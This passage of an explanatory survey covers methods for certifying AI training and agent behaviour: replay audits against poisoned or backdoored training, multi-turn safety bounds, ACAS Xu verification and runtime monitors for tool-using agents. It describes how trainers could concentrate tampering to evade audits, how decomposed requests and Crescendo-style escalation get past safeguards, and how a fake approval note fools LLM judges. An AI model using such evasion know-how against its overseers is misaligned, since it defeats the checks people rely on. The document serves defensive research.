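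In the ideal case, replaying a false update always exposes it. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a false update goes undetected with probability 0.99, and 300 false updates all go undetected with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A trainer who could restart freely would need about 20 attempts on average to produce a tape with all 300 undetected. To prevent this, the recording program generates a new one-time number for each run, and the verifier allows only one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

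Smaller numbers of false updates are much harder to catch. This matters because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. A trainer who added one undeclared document to each of 250 updates would have an 8% chance of going undetected, but adding ten documents to each of 25 updates would raise that chance to 78%. This calculation doesn't address whether such a concentrated attack would still work. Replaying 10% of updates would reduce the 78% to 7% but take more computation. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the method caught nearly all tampering at the levels that published attacks use, but the tampering was spread evenly over the run.

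The proven bound is also much weaker than 0.99 for weight changes that the sums do not reveal, because only the one randomly chosen weight can expose them. If such a change alters 1% of the weights, a replay detects it one time in a hundred. The probability that three hundred such updates would all go undetected is 97%. Liu and Sharma tried to produce harmful changes of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters, using an optimiser with access to the sums, and the fingerprint detected every attempt. The 5% figure therefore relies on experiments as well as on the theorem.

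### What the tape costs and what it assumes

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, using two GPUs and 100 million tokens, a small part of a full run at that size. With 1% of updates replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Checking the tape takes one CPU core and a fixed amount of memory. The verifier learns little about the training method, and the trainer can keep undeclared data private but cannot hide that it exists.

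The program, rather than the verifier, does all the replays of training steps. It runs on machines that the trainer controls, so the guarantee fails if the trainer can alter the program or extract its secrets. Liu and Sharma protect the program with obfuscation, which makes its code very hard to understand or change. They chose obfuscation because it is faster than a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a stronger alternative that attaches a cryptographic proof to everything a program does. However, their proofs assume the stronger alternative, and they call the security of obfuscation an engineering assumption.

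Liu and Sharma gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a tape, and it failed. This is weak evidence that tapes are hard to forge, because a dishonest trainer could spend months trying. They did not commission a full professional audit, and cryptographers have broken obfuscated ciphers of this general type before.

Liu and Sharma also make no claim about what the starting weights contain, although the verifier can inspect them. If a run starts from someone else's pretrained model, it inherits any backdoor in that model. Random starting weights are not automatically safe either, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor in some networks through the random numbers alone. Every update on the tape would still be correct. One remedy is to derive the starting weights, and any other random numbers, from a seed that the trainer cannot choose.

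### Letting outsiders do the replay

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a committee to do the replays, so it does not need a tamper-proof program on the trainer's machine. The trainer publishes commitments to the run, and the committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of it. The committee compares its gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, with the trainer's, and rejects the run if they differ by more than honest runs do on different chips. This adds 14.3% to the computation. In the tests, the committee caught every ordinary deviation, such as skipped data or lower-precision arithmetic, and attacks designed to stay within the permitted difference never changed the model's behaviour in the way the attacker wanted.

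OVIG needs a committee with an honest majority and access to the training data, and an honest measurement of the permitted difference. It covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state, whereas Training Witnesses compares the full optimizer state.

The method also relies on a deposit, which trainers lose if they are caught cheating. Suppose cheating brings in $10,000 if it succeeds and the committee catches it 20% of the time. The expected gain is then $8,000, so the deposit has to exceed $40,000 to make cheating unprofitable. This may deter a company that wants to save on computing costs, but it would not deter someone who values a backdoor in a widely used model at far more than the deposit.

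In *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor checks each training step as soon as it finishes, which can stop a dishonest run early. The auditor recomputes only the last layers, which can be three times faster than the training step, but needs the same hardware as the trainer and full access to the data and weights. The tests covered only models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When the auditor recomputed just the final layer, most of the models showed a clear difference once 10% of a batch was poisoned, but one showed it only at 50%.

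Another option is trusted hardware, where a protected area of a chip runs the training and signs a statement about which program it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

### A correct record of harmful training

Even if one of these methods works perfectly, it will pass a truthfully declared training run whose data teaches the model to do harm. Seddik and colleagues trained a small Llama model on batches in which a quarter of the examples were poisoned. The model then refused 88% of legitimate requests that contained the trigger, compared with 0.2% after clean training. Their auditor can detect the poisoning if the trainer claims to have used a clean batch. But if the trainer declares the poisoned batch, the auditor's replay gives the same weights and the step passes.

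Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the same limit for data in general. A system can prove that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is right.

A correct record is still useful because investigators can use it to identify which data to examine, and the trainer cannot swap that data for a cleaner set after something goes wrong. Under the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a trainer could also prove that the training data passed a declared content filter. That would guarantee that the filter ran, but not that it caught everything harmful.

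A developer might unknowingly collect a few hundred poisoned documents, declare the whole dataset and train exactly as promised. The certificate would be valid even if those documents had given the model a backdoor.

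## From safe steps to safe sequences

Even a perfect record of training does not cover what the trained model does afterward. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and whether an action does harm can depend on earlier ones. A guarantee for an agent therefore has to cover whole sequences of actions and observations.

A sequence property is a condition on a whole trace. A checker can enforce "never delete a file" by looking at one action at a time. It cannot enforce "never send an email after reading a file of credentials" this way, because whether an email is harmless or a leak depends on the earlier actions in the trace.

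### Reading a file, then sending an email

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use the term "safety drift" for traces in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the whole trace violates a safety property. They describe an agent's situation by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that reads a file of credentials moves to "elevated". If it then sends an email, which uses the network and cannot be undone, it moves to "violated" and stays there.

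They ran 40 multi-step tasks in a simulated environment, using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet as the agent. This produced 357 traces with 2,947 steps.

| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) |

They used these traces to estimate how likely an agent is to move from any one risk level to another in one step. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance was below 5% from any starting level.

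Judging each step separately worked poorly. A second model that saw only the current action flagged 20 of the 38 test traces with a violation and 13 of the 34 without one. When it also saw the previous two actions, it flagged 22 traces with a violation and 16 without. A monitor that used the estimated probabilities flagged 36 traces with a violation, on average 3.7 steps before it occurred, and 4 without. But the monitor tracks the same risk levels that define a violation in this study, which gives it an advantage over a model that has to judge from general knowledge.

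The violation rates are probably too high, because the rules record which tool an agent used but not what it sent. An agent that removes all personal details before emailing a summary gets the same label as one that leaks them. The rules also don't account for the order of actions. Suppose an agent sends a harmless greeting, then reads a file of credentials, then permanently deletes a local file. It has used the network, read credentials and done something irreversible, so it counts as a violator even though no credentials left the machine.

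Dhodapkar and Pishori also derive that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. This follows because the model has no state for finishing the task and gives every risk level some chance of leading to a violation. In the experiment, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation.

An attacker can create such sequences on purpose. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write a function that returns the first half of a deletion command. The user then asks for a function that returns the location of the entire disk. Finally, the user asks the agent to join the two results and run them, without mentioning deletion or the disk.

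### Multiplying the chance of safety

Suppose a model stays safe in each turn of a conversation with probability at least p, whatever has happened in the earlier turns. The chance that it stays safe for two turns is the chance that it stays safe in the first, times the chance that it stays safe in the second given that it was safe in the first. Both factors are at least p, so the product is at least p². By the same argument, the chance that it stays safe for k turns is at least pᵏ.

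For p = 0.95, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. With this p, anyone who requires a 90% chance of safety can allow only two turns. A 95% guarantee over 50 turns requires p to be about 0.999, and a 99% guarantee over 1,000 turns requires about 0.99999.

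The bound may be far below the true probability. For example, a random setting chosen once at the start might have a 5% chance of making the model fail in the first turn, and otherwise leave it safe in every turn. The model's chance of staying safe for 50 turns is then 95%, but the bound is only 8%. If the turns are independent and each is safe with probability exactly p, the true probability equals the bound, pᵏ. Liu and colleagues use such a system to prove that no better bound holds in general.

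A proof with no probability of error does not weaken in this way, because 1ᵏ is 1. So in the poisoning certificates for generated text, the smallest certificate of any token in an answer could cover the whole answer.

### An attacker who reads the replies

Most estimates from ordinary testing don't meet the condition "whatever has happened in the earlier turns". For example, a model might give its first reply in a formal or a chatty style, each half the time. In the formal style, it answers follow-up question A unsafely 10% of the time and question B never. In the chatty style, the rates are reversed. A test that always asks A, or always asks B, gives a 5% failure rate. An attacker who reads the first reply and picks the riskier question succeeds 10% of the time. The correct p is therefore 0.90, and the bound over ten such exchanges is 0.35, not the 0.60 calculated from the test results.

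Real attacks adapt. Crescendo, an attack published by Mark Russinovich and colleagues, starts with harmless questions and escalates step by step, using the model's replies. Liu and colleagues cite near-perfect success against deployed models in fewer than ten turns, and success rates above 70% for human attackers in multi-turn conversations. A value of p measured on single prompts cannot be used in the formula, because the later turns of such a conversation follow earlier exchanges that single-prompt tests don't include.

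### A certificate for conversations

Liu and colleagues set out to certify whole conversations against adaptive attackers. They represent the conversation so far by its embedding, a point in a space divided into safe and unsafe regions. In each turn, the attacker sees the current point and chooses a message, the model replies at random according to its usual probabilities, and the conversation moves to a new point. They aim to certify the lowest probability, over all permitted attackers, that the conversation stays in the safe region for k turns.

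The formal guarantee covers only attacks that change a few characters of a reference message, up to five in the main experiments. Misspelling "lock" as "lok" is within the limit, but rewriting the request or approaching it through a story is not. Liu and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover attacks such as Crescendo, which rely on the meaning of the messages.

To improve on pᵏ, the paper divides the safe region into modes, which are clusters of similar conversations. Running a standard clustering method on 500 harmless dialogues produced four modes. Each mode has a minimum probability that a turn stays safe and within the mode, and each move between modes has its own minimum probability of being safe. The bound is the product of these probabilities along the worst possible route through the modes. In the paper's example, a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. With minimum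 probabilities of 0.98 for a turn within a mode and 0.7 for a change, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. The pᵏ bound with p = 0.9 is 0.12.

The gain depends on the subject changing only three times. An attacker who can steer the conversation could change the subject every turn, which would reduce the bound to 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.001. A certificate is valid against such an attacker only if it covers this case or something rules the case out.

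The table gives results for six models, all from 2023 or 2024. The last column in each half shows the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe under an escalating attack.

| Model | 5 turns: claimed bound | pᵏ | Safe in tests | 10 turns: claimed bound | pᵏ | Safe in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.44 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.42 | 74% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 58% |
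| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 62% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 55% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 46% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 30% |

Even if they hold, these bounds are too low to be useful. The best one allows a 45% chance of an unsafe reply within five turns. For LLaMA-2, the claimed bound at 20 turns is 0.02.

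Liu and colleagues note that the models did better in the tests than the bounds require. This is weak support, because the test attack followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the replies. If the real Crescendo attack succeeds almost every time within ten turns, the share of safe conversations is close to zero, well below most of the claimed bounds. That would not contradict the theorem, which excludes such attacks, but it would mean that the bounds don't estimate safety in practice.

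### Why persistence cannot improve the bound

The paper's other route to a better bound is a property called safety persistence. A system has this property, with parameters α and β, if every turn that starts in the safe region has a probability of at least β, whatever the attacker does, of both keeping the conversation safe and leaving its distance from the unsafe region at least (1 − α) times what it was before. From this the paper derives a lower bound of βᵏ, which it presents as an improvement on pᵏ whenever β is greater than p.

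By the paper's definitions, β is never greater than p. A turn that meets both conditions leaves the conversation safe, so staying safe is at least as likely as meeting both. For example, if 90 turns in 100 stay safe and 8 of those 90 end up much closer to the unsafe region, only 82 meet both conditions. The inequality holds for every starting point and every attacker, so it also holds for the worst case, which p measures. The theorem that gives βᵏ is correct, but pᵏ is always at least as good.

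In the paper's illustration, persistence with β = 0.98 allows five turns at 90% safety, while the ordinary bound with p = 0.9 allows one. No single system can have both values, because if β is 0.98, p is at least 0.98. With that p, the ordinary bound also allows five turns.

In the experiments, the estimates for LLaMA-2 were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p. The true β cannot exceed p, but the estimate of β can exceed that of p because both come from samples. For β, Liu and colleagues drew 100 pairs of a conversation and a message in each mode and counted how many met both conditions. A difference of 0.01 corresponds to one pair in 100. An average over random pairs can also exceed the worst case, which is the value used in the theorem.

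The claimed bounds in the table come from a formula that combines modes with persistence. For any route through the modes, this formula equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β once for every change of mode, so it cannot give a higher number than modes alone. But for LLaMA-2 at five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone. These two figures cannot both follow from the printed formulas with the same estimates.

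That leaves pᵏ, which is valid if p is a worst case. The experiments test about 100 random misspellings per mode, but there are more than 10¹³ ways to replace five letters in a 50-character message, and an attacker needs only one that works. The experiments don't take a vote over noisy copies, as randomized smoothing does, so the share of safe replies only estimates how often the system replies safely when typing errors are random.

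### Correct advice and colliding aircraft

Exact proofs of single outputs avoid the shrinking probabilities, but they can still miss what happens over a sequence. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns. Its original design was a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to reproduce an early prototype of it in less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network then uses the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft to score five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. A wrong choice can be worse than none because, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*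 (2026) notes, it could send an aircraft towards the intruder.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties of these networks. The table shows five of the properties.

| Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
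| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found |

Some of these proofs took more than a day, though the best tools of 2026 decide all the competition's ACAS Xu problems.

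All these properties concern one output for one set of readings, and proving one can do little to show that a flight is safe. The property in the top row applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, the aircraft with the system is flying at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder is flying at least 960. The aircraft are therefore less than a second from meeting. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which in that time moves the aircraft sideways by about 20 feet. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet at the same altitude, so if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the turn that the networks provably advise comes too late to prevent one.

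Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

### Working backwards from a collision

That question requires closed-loop verification, which analyses a network together with whatever it controls, rather than open-loop verification, which covers the network alone. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out a closed-loop analysis under assumptions that favour the system. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A failure under these conditions can't be attributed to sensor errors, the aircraft's response to advice or the intruder's manoeuvres.

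Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, so that the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. It then works backwards in steps of one second:

1. It divides all possible near-collisions into small groups, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given each possible turn.
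3. It runs the networks on those earlier positions and keeps only the ones where the system would really have advised that turn.
4. It repeats this until no earlier positions remain, in which case the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case it has found a complete path to a near-collision.

Rounding changes the system slightly, so Bak and Tran replayed each path with the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again. They usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute.

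In one of these encounters, the system itself causes the danger. An aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second, and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, starting about 61,500 feet away. Given their starting positions and speeds, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight on. After seven seconds the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps the aircraft turning right for almost a minute. This brings the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they end up 254 feet apart.

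Another encounter, lasting 159 seconds, probably goes wrong because of how the system measures angles. It records the intruder's direction on a scale from −180 to 180 degrees, where both ends mean "directly behind". When the intruder crosses that line, the input jumps from one end of the scale to the other, and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. A robustness certificate for small changes in the input would not cover this jump, even though the aircraft have hardly moved.

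Simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Each batch contained on average about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. In the simulated same-altitude near-collisions, the aircraft with the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882. The usual measure of such systems compares the number of near-collisions with and without them over many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

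Bak and Tran did prove that no near-collision can occur in part of the range, when the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks fail. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs to the same grid, so an operator would have to install the rounding as well as the networks. It checks for near-collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft can close by more than 2,000 feet in that time. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the proof to continuous time.

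### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Most tools for closed-loop verification use forward reachability analysis. They compute the set of states the system could be in after one step, use that set to compute the possible states after the next step, and so on. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes how early versions of these tools combined a network verifier with existing software for physical systems.

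Overestimates compound over a sequence because each step starts from the overestimate of the previous one. Suppose a controller steadies a value x by adding −x/2 to it at every step, and x starts between −1 and 1. After one step x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. A tool that computes separate ranges for x and for the correction gets [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] at the first step, and adds them to get [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps its range extends to about 58 in each direction, so it cannot prove that the system is stable, even though it is.

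In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle because the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and physics of real autonomous systems. Their own method, CLIPPER, combines a copy of the network for each time step with linear bounds on the physics and analyses the whole run as one large network, which keeps track of how x and its correction depend on each other. CLIPPER can then use the same branch-and-bound methods and graphics processors as open-loop verifiers. They report significant improvements over earlier tools. CLIPPER checks that every run reaches a goal at some step and that no run enters an unsafe state at any step, which are both properties of sequences.

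*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks in the yearly competition for closed-loop tools. The benchmarks are the same as in 2025. One tool, CROWN-Reach, extends the open-loop winner α,β-CROWN. In a cruise control problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. A collision avoidance problem uses nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each. These networks are far smaller than the largest one in the open-loop competition's table above, which has 138 million parameters.

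These proofs also end at a fixed time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removes the time limit in two steps. First, a proof about the physics, without any network, establishes which actions are permissible in each state, so that a controller that picks only permissible actions stays safe forever. A verifier then checks that the network picks only those actions. Earlier researchers had produced a physical proof of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance. The check on the network is open-loop, as it was in 2017, but the required outputs now come from an invariant. Checking single outputs is enough to guarantee a safe sequence if someone has proved that meeting the conditions on each output keeps the system safe. Nobody had proved this for the properties in *Reluplex*, which were sensible rules for particular situations.

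Both approaches rely on equations for how aircraft and cars move. No comparable equations describe an inbox, a company's files and the people who reply to an agent's messages. A list of permissible actions does not need such equations if it depends only on facts that ordinary software can record, such as whether the agent has opened a file of credentials.

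## Enforcing rules on sequences from outside the model

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software has to turn that text into an action, such as moving money or opening a file, and it can block the action instead. A monitor at this point, like the wrapper that kept an agent within its $100 budget, can guarantee that no sequence of actions breaks a given rule, even if nobody can predict what the model will write. Most monitors have to store some information about earlier steps, because steps that look safe individually can form a harmful sequence.

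### A monitor with two states

Suppose a customer service agent may read customer data only after the customer has logged in. A monitor for this rule needs two states, "locked" and "open", and starts in "locked".

| State | Proposed action | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Read data | Block | Locked |
| Locked | Log in, and the login tool reports failure | Allow | Locked |
| Locked | Log in, and the login tool reports success | Allow | Open |
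| Open | Read data | Allow | Open |
| Open | Log out | Allow | Locked |
| Either | Anything else | Allow | Unchanged |

Suppose the agent proposes seven actions: read, log in with a wrong password, read, log in with the right password, read, log out, read. The monitor's states after these actions are, in order, locked, locked, locked, open, open, locked, locked. It blocks the first, second and fourth reads and allows the third, which falls between the successful login and the logout.

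The proof uses the invariant that whenever the monitor is open, a customer has logged in and has not logged out since. This holds at the start, when the monitor is locked, and no row of the table breaks it. The monitor allows reads only in the open state, so no trace of any length contains a read without a prior login. The proof holds even if the model is incompetent or hostile. But the monitor must get the login result from the login tool. If it relied on the model's output, the model could unlock the data by writing that the customer had logged in.

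This monitor would let the agent read Bob's orders after Alice logs in. To prevent that, the monitor has to store the customer's identity and compare it with the owner of each order. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses monitors that store such values and keep counters, for example to limit the daily transfers to each recipient. Running such a monitor takes little computation, because each action requires only one transition. Analysing its rules in advance can be much harder. If the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether the rules would ever block anything, for the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. A program can always tell if the counters only go up and some further restrictions hold.

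### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that every offending trace breaks at an identifiable moment, after which nothing can repair the violation. The login rule is a safety property because a trace breaks it at the moment of the forbidden read. Schneider's own example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which a two-state monitor can enforce.

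"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because however long the confirmation has been missing, it might still come. Ray proves that a monitor that must allow or block each action immediately cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a sequence that would have satisfied the rule. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives does better, but some actions cannot be delayed.

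Adding a deadline can turn a rule into a safety property. Schneider notes that "no user waits forever" is not a safety property, while "no user waits longer than a fixed time" is, because a trace violates it once a user has waited past that time. Even then, a monitor may only be able to detect the violation, since blocking actions does not stop time from passing.

Rules about information are harder still to enforce, because a monitor sees one trace at a time and some leaks are visible only when traces are compared. Suppose an agent emails "Done" at nine o'clock if a secret answer is yes and at ten if it is no. Neither trace reveals the leak on its own. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the secret", but this also blocks many harmless messages.

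Other rules fail because the monitor can misjudge whether they have been broken. "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" is broken at a clear moment, but the monitor has to recognise personal data. Ray points out that this takes a judge, usually another language model, which makes mistakes. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. In a live test, a judge with three billion parameters cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

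### Shields for systems that cannot stop

A monitor can safely block an email agent's actions, because an unsent email breaks none of these rules, but blocking a moving car's commands may not keep it safe. A shield is a monitor for a learned controller, such as a network that steers a robot, and can replace a dangerous action with a safer one. It usually needs a model of the surroundings to identify dangerous actions.

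Suppose a car moves along numbered squares towards a wall at square 10, and each second it can change its speed by at most one square per second. It is on square 6 with speed 2, and its network outputs speed 3. The move to square 9 hits nothing, so a monitor that checks only the next position allows it. But the car can then slow only to speed 2, which takes it into the wall. A shield has to reject the acceleration to speed 3, one step before the crash. If the car stays at speed 2 instead, it reaches square 8, slows to 1, reaches square 9 and stops.

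Engineers can take the rules for a shield from the proofs about permissible actions for cars and aircraft. The shield enforces these rules during operation, so engineers don't have to verify in advance that the network always picks a permissible action.

### Agent-C: checking tool calls as the model writes them

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor called Agent-C for agents that call software tools. Developers write rules in a small language with words such as Before, After and Forall. One rule for an online shop requires that, before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up a user by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and that user must own the order. Agent-C translates the rule into logic, here in simplified form:

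∀t: (call t opens order o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (call t′ identifies user u, and u owns o)

The trace does not record who owns an order, so the tools' developers supply read-only functions that look up the owner in the database.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to check whether the extended trace could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it could, the call runs. If not, or if Z3 runs out of time, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. With open models, Agent-C can return to the start of the call and sample different tokens. This requires token probabilities, which companies with closed models do not reveal, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again. After a set number of failures, Agent-C sends the model an error message instead.

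Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. This does not guarantee that the agent will take the later action that an After rule requires. For example, if a rule says that an agent must close every file it opens, opening a file passes the check because the agent could still close it later. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, and the file stays open. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without this error.

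The experiments used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), with a language model playing the customer. For each business, Kamath and colleagues added 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's order. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, another rule checker, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent is following a written policy.

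| Business and model | Guardrail | Tasks without a violation | Tasks completed | Harm in hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | None | 35.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| | DynaGuard | 69.4% | 17.0% | 0% |
| | AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% | 0% |
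| | Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 70.0% | 42.0% | 11.8% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 43.5% | 0% |

The theorem predicts the 100% scores, so the effect on task success is more informative. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so preventing violations can raise the score even if the model gets no better at the tasks. This could explain Claude's whole gain of 3.9 points on shop tasks, because the unrestricted agent broke the policy in 7% of them. Blocking a forbidden call doesn't ensure that the model finds a permitted way to finish, and with the open model on airline tasks, Agent-C completed slightly fewer tasks than AgentSpec.

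Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with the guardrail and 333 without one. Writing the rules may need less expertise than one would expect, since a smaller Qwen model scored the same with shop rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the English policy as it did with the handwritten rules.

Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data its checks rely on. If two agents each see that an order has not been refunded, they might both refund it, and the customer would get the money twice even though each agent's trace complies.

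### Containment Verification: proving the software around the model

Agent-C's theorem covers an algorithm, so a bug in the program that implements it could still let a forbidden call through. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of code directly, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the model as a procedure with no code inside that may return any value of type Action, so the proof has to cover every action in every order, including requests for forbidden files and tools.

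They applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. In the proof, its interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps.

Moon and Varshney use a refinement proof, which compares two state machines. One is a short specification that describes only permitted behaviour, and the other is an operational model of what PocketFlow's main loop does. They prove that the two machines start in matching states and that every step of the operational model corresponds to a permitted step of the specification.

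For example, if the model asks to read a file in the workspace, the loop reads it, and the specification makes the same permitted read. If the model asks for a password file elsewhere on the computer, the loop rejects the request, and the specification records that nothing happened. If a bug let the loop read the password file, the specification would have no matching step, and Dafny would reject the proof. By induction, every run of the loop matches a run of the specification, and no run of the specification breaks the policy. Dafny then translates the verified program into Python to run it.

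Claude models wrote the specification and the proofs. A language model that can see the code might write a specification that just describes the code, bugs included, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that states the safety property. They also deliberately damaged the proofs and required Dafny to reject the damaged versions. These checks can miss an empty guarantee. In a test where that step could see the code, the result passed every check even though its safety property was about a field the program never filled in. In the same way, a program that records no uploads satisfies the property "every recorded upload goes to an approved server."

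### What "independent of alignment" means

A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers intend. Moon and Varshney call their guarantee independent of alignment because their proof requires no assumptions about the model's goals, training or ability. The guarantee for the two-state login monitor doesn't require them either.

The claim is about the proof, so a misaligned model in verified software could still cause harm. Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed system can fail, of which Dafny detects only the first: the refinement proof fails, an effect bypasses the interface, or the policy does not express what its writers wanted.

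A monitor proved to enforce its policy can still miss many unsafe actions if the policy is incomplete. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a gate that uses the proof checker Lean to check each proposed file operation against stated conditions. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions inserted into the test, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The conditions that needed extending could be identified from the log of missed actions.

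The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", a proof that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out very little. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking what a command does instead of its name. Its monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the system, observes which files it reads and where it tries to send data, and applies the effects to the real system only if the policy allows them. It can therefore allow an agent to upload a report, then refuse the same command after the agent has copied confidential data into the report.

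Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their policy enforces seven properties on traces of any length, such as never sending secret data to an outside server. In tests with recorded coding tasks, the monitor blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. A language model acting as the monitor caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When the language model was also given Tether's rules, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the attacks.

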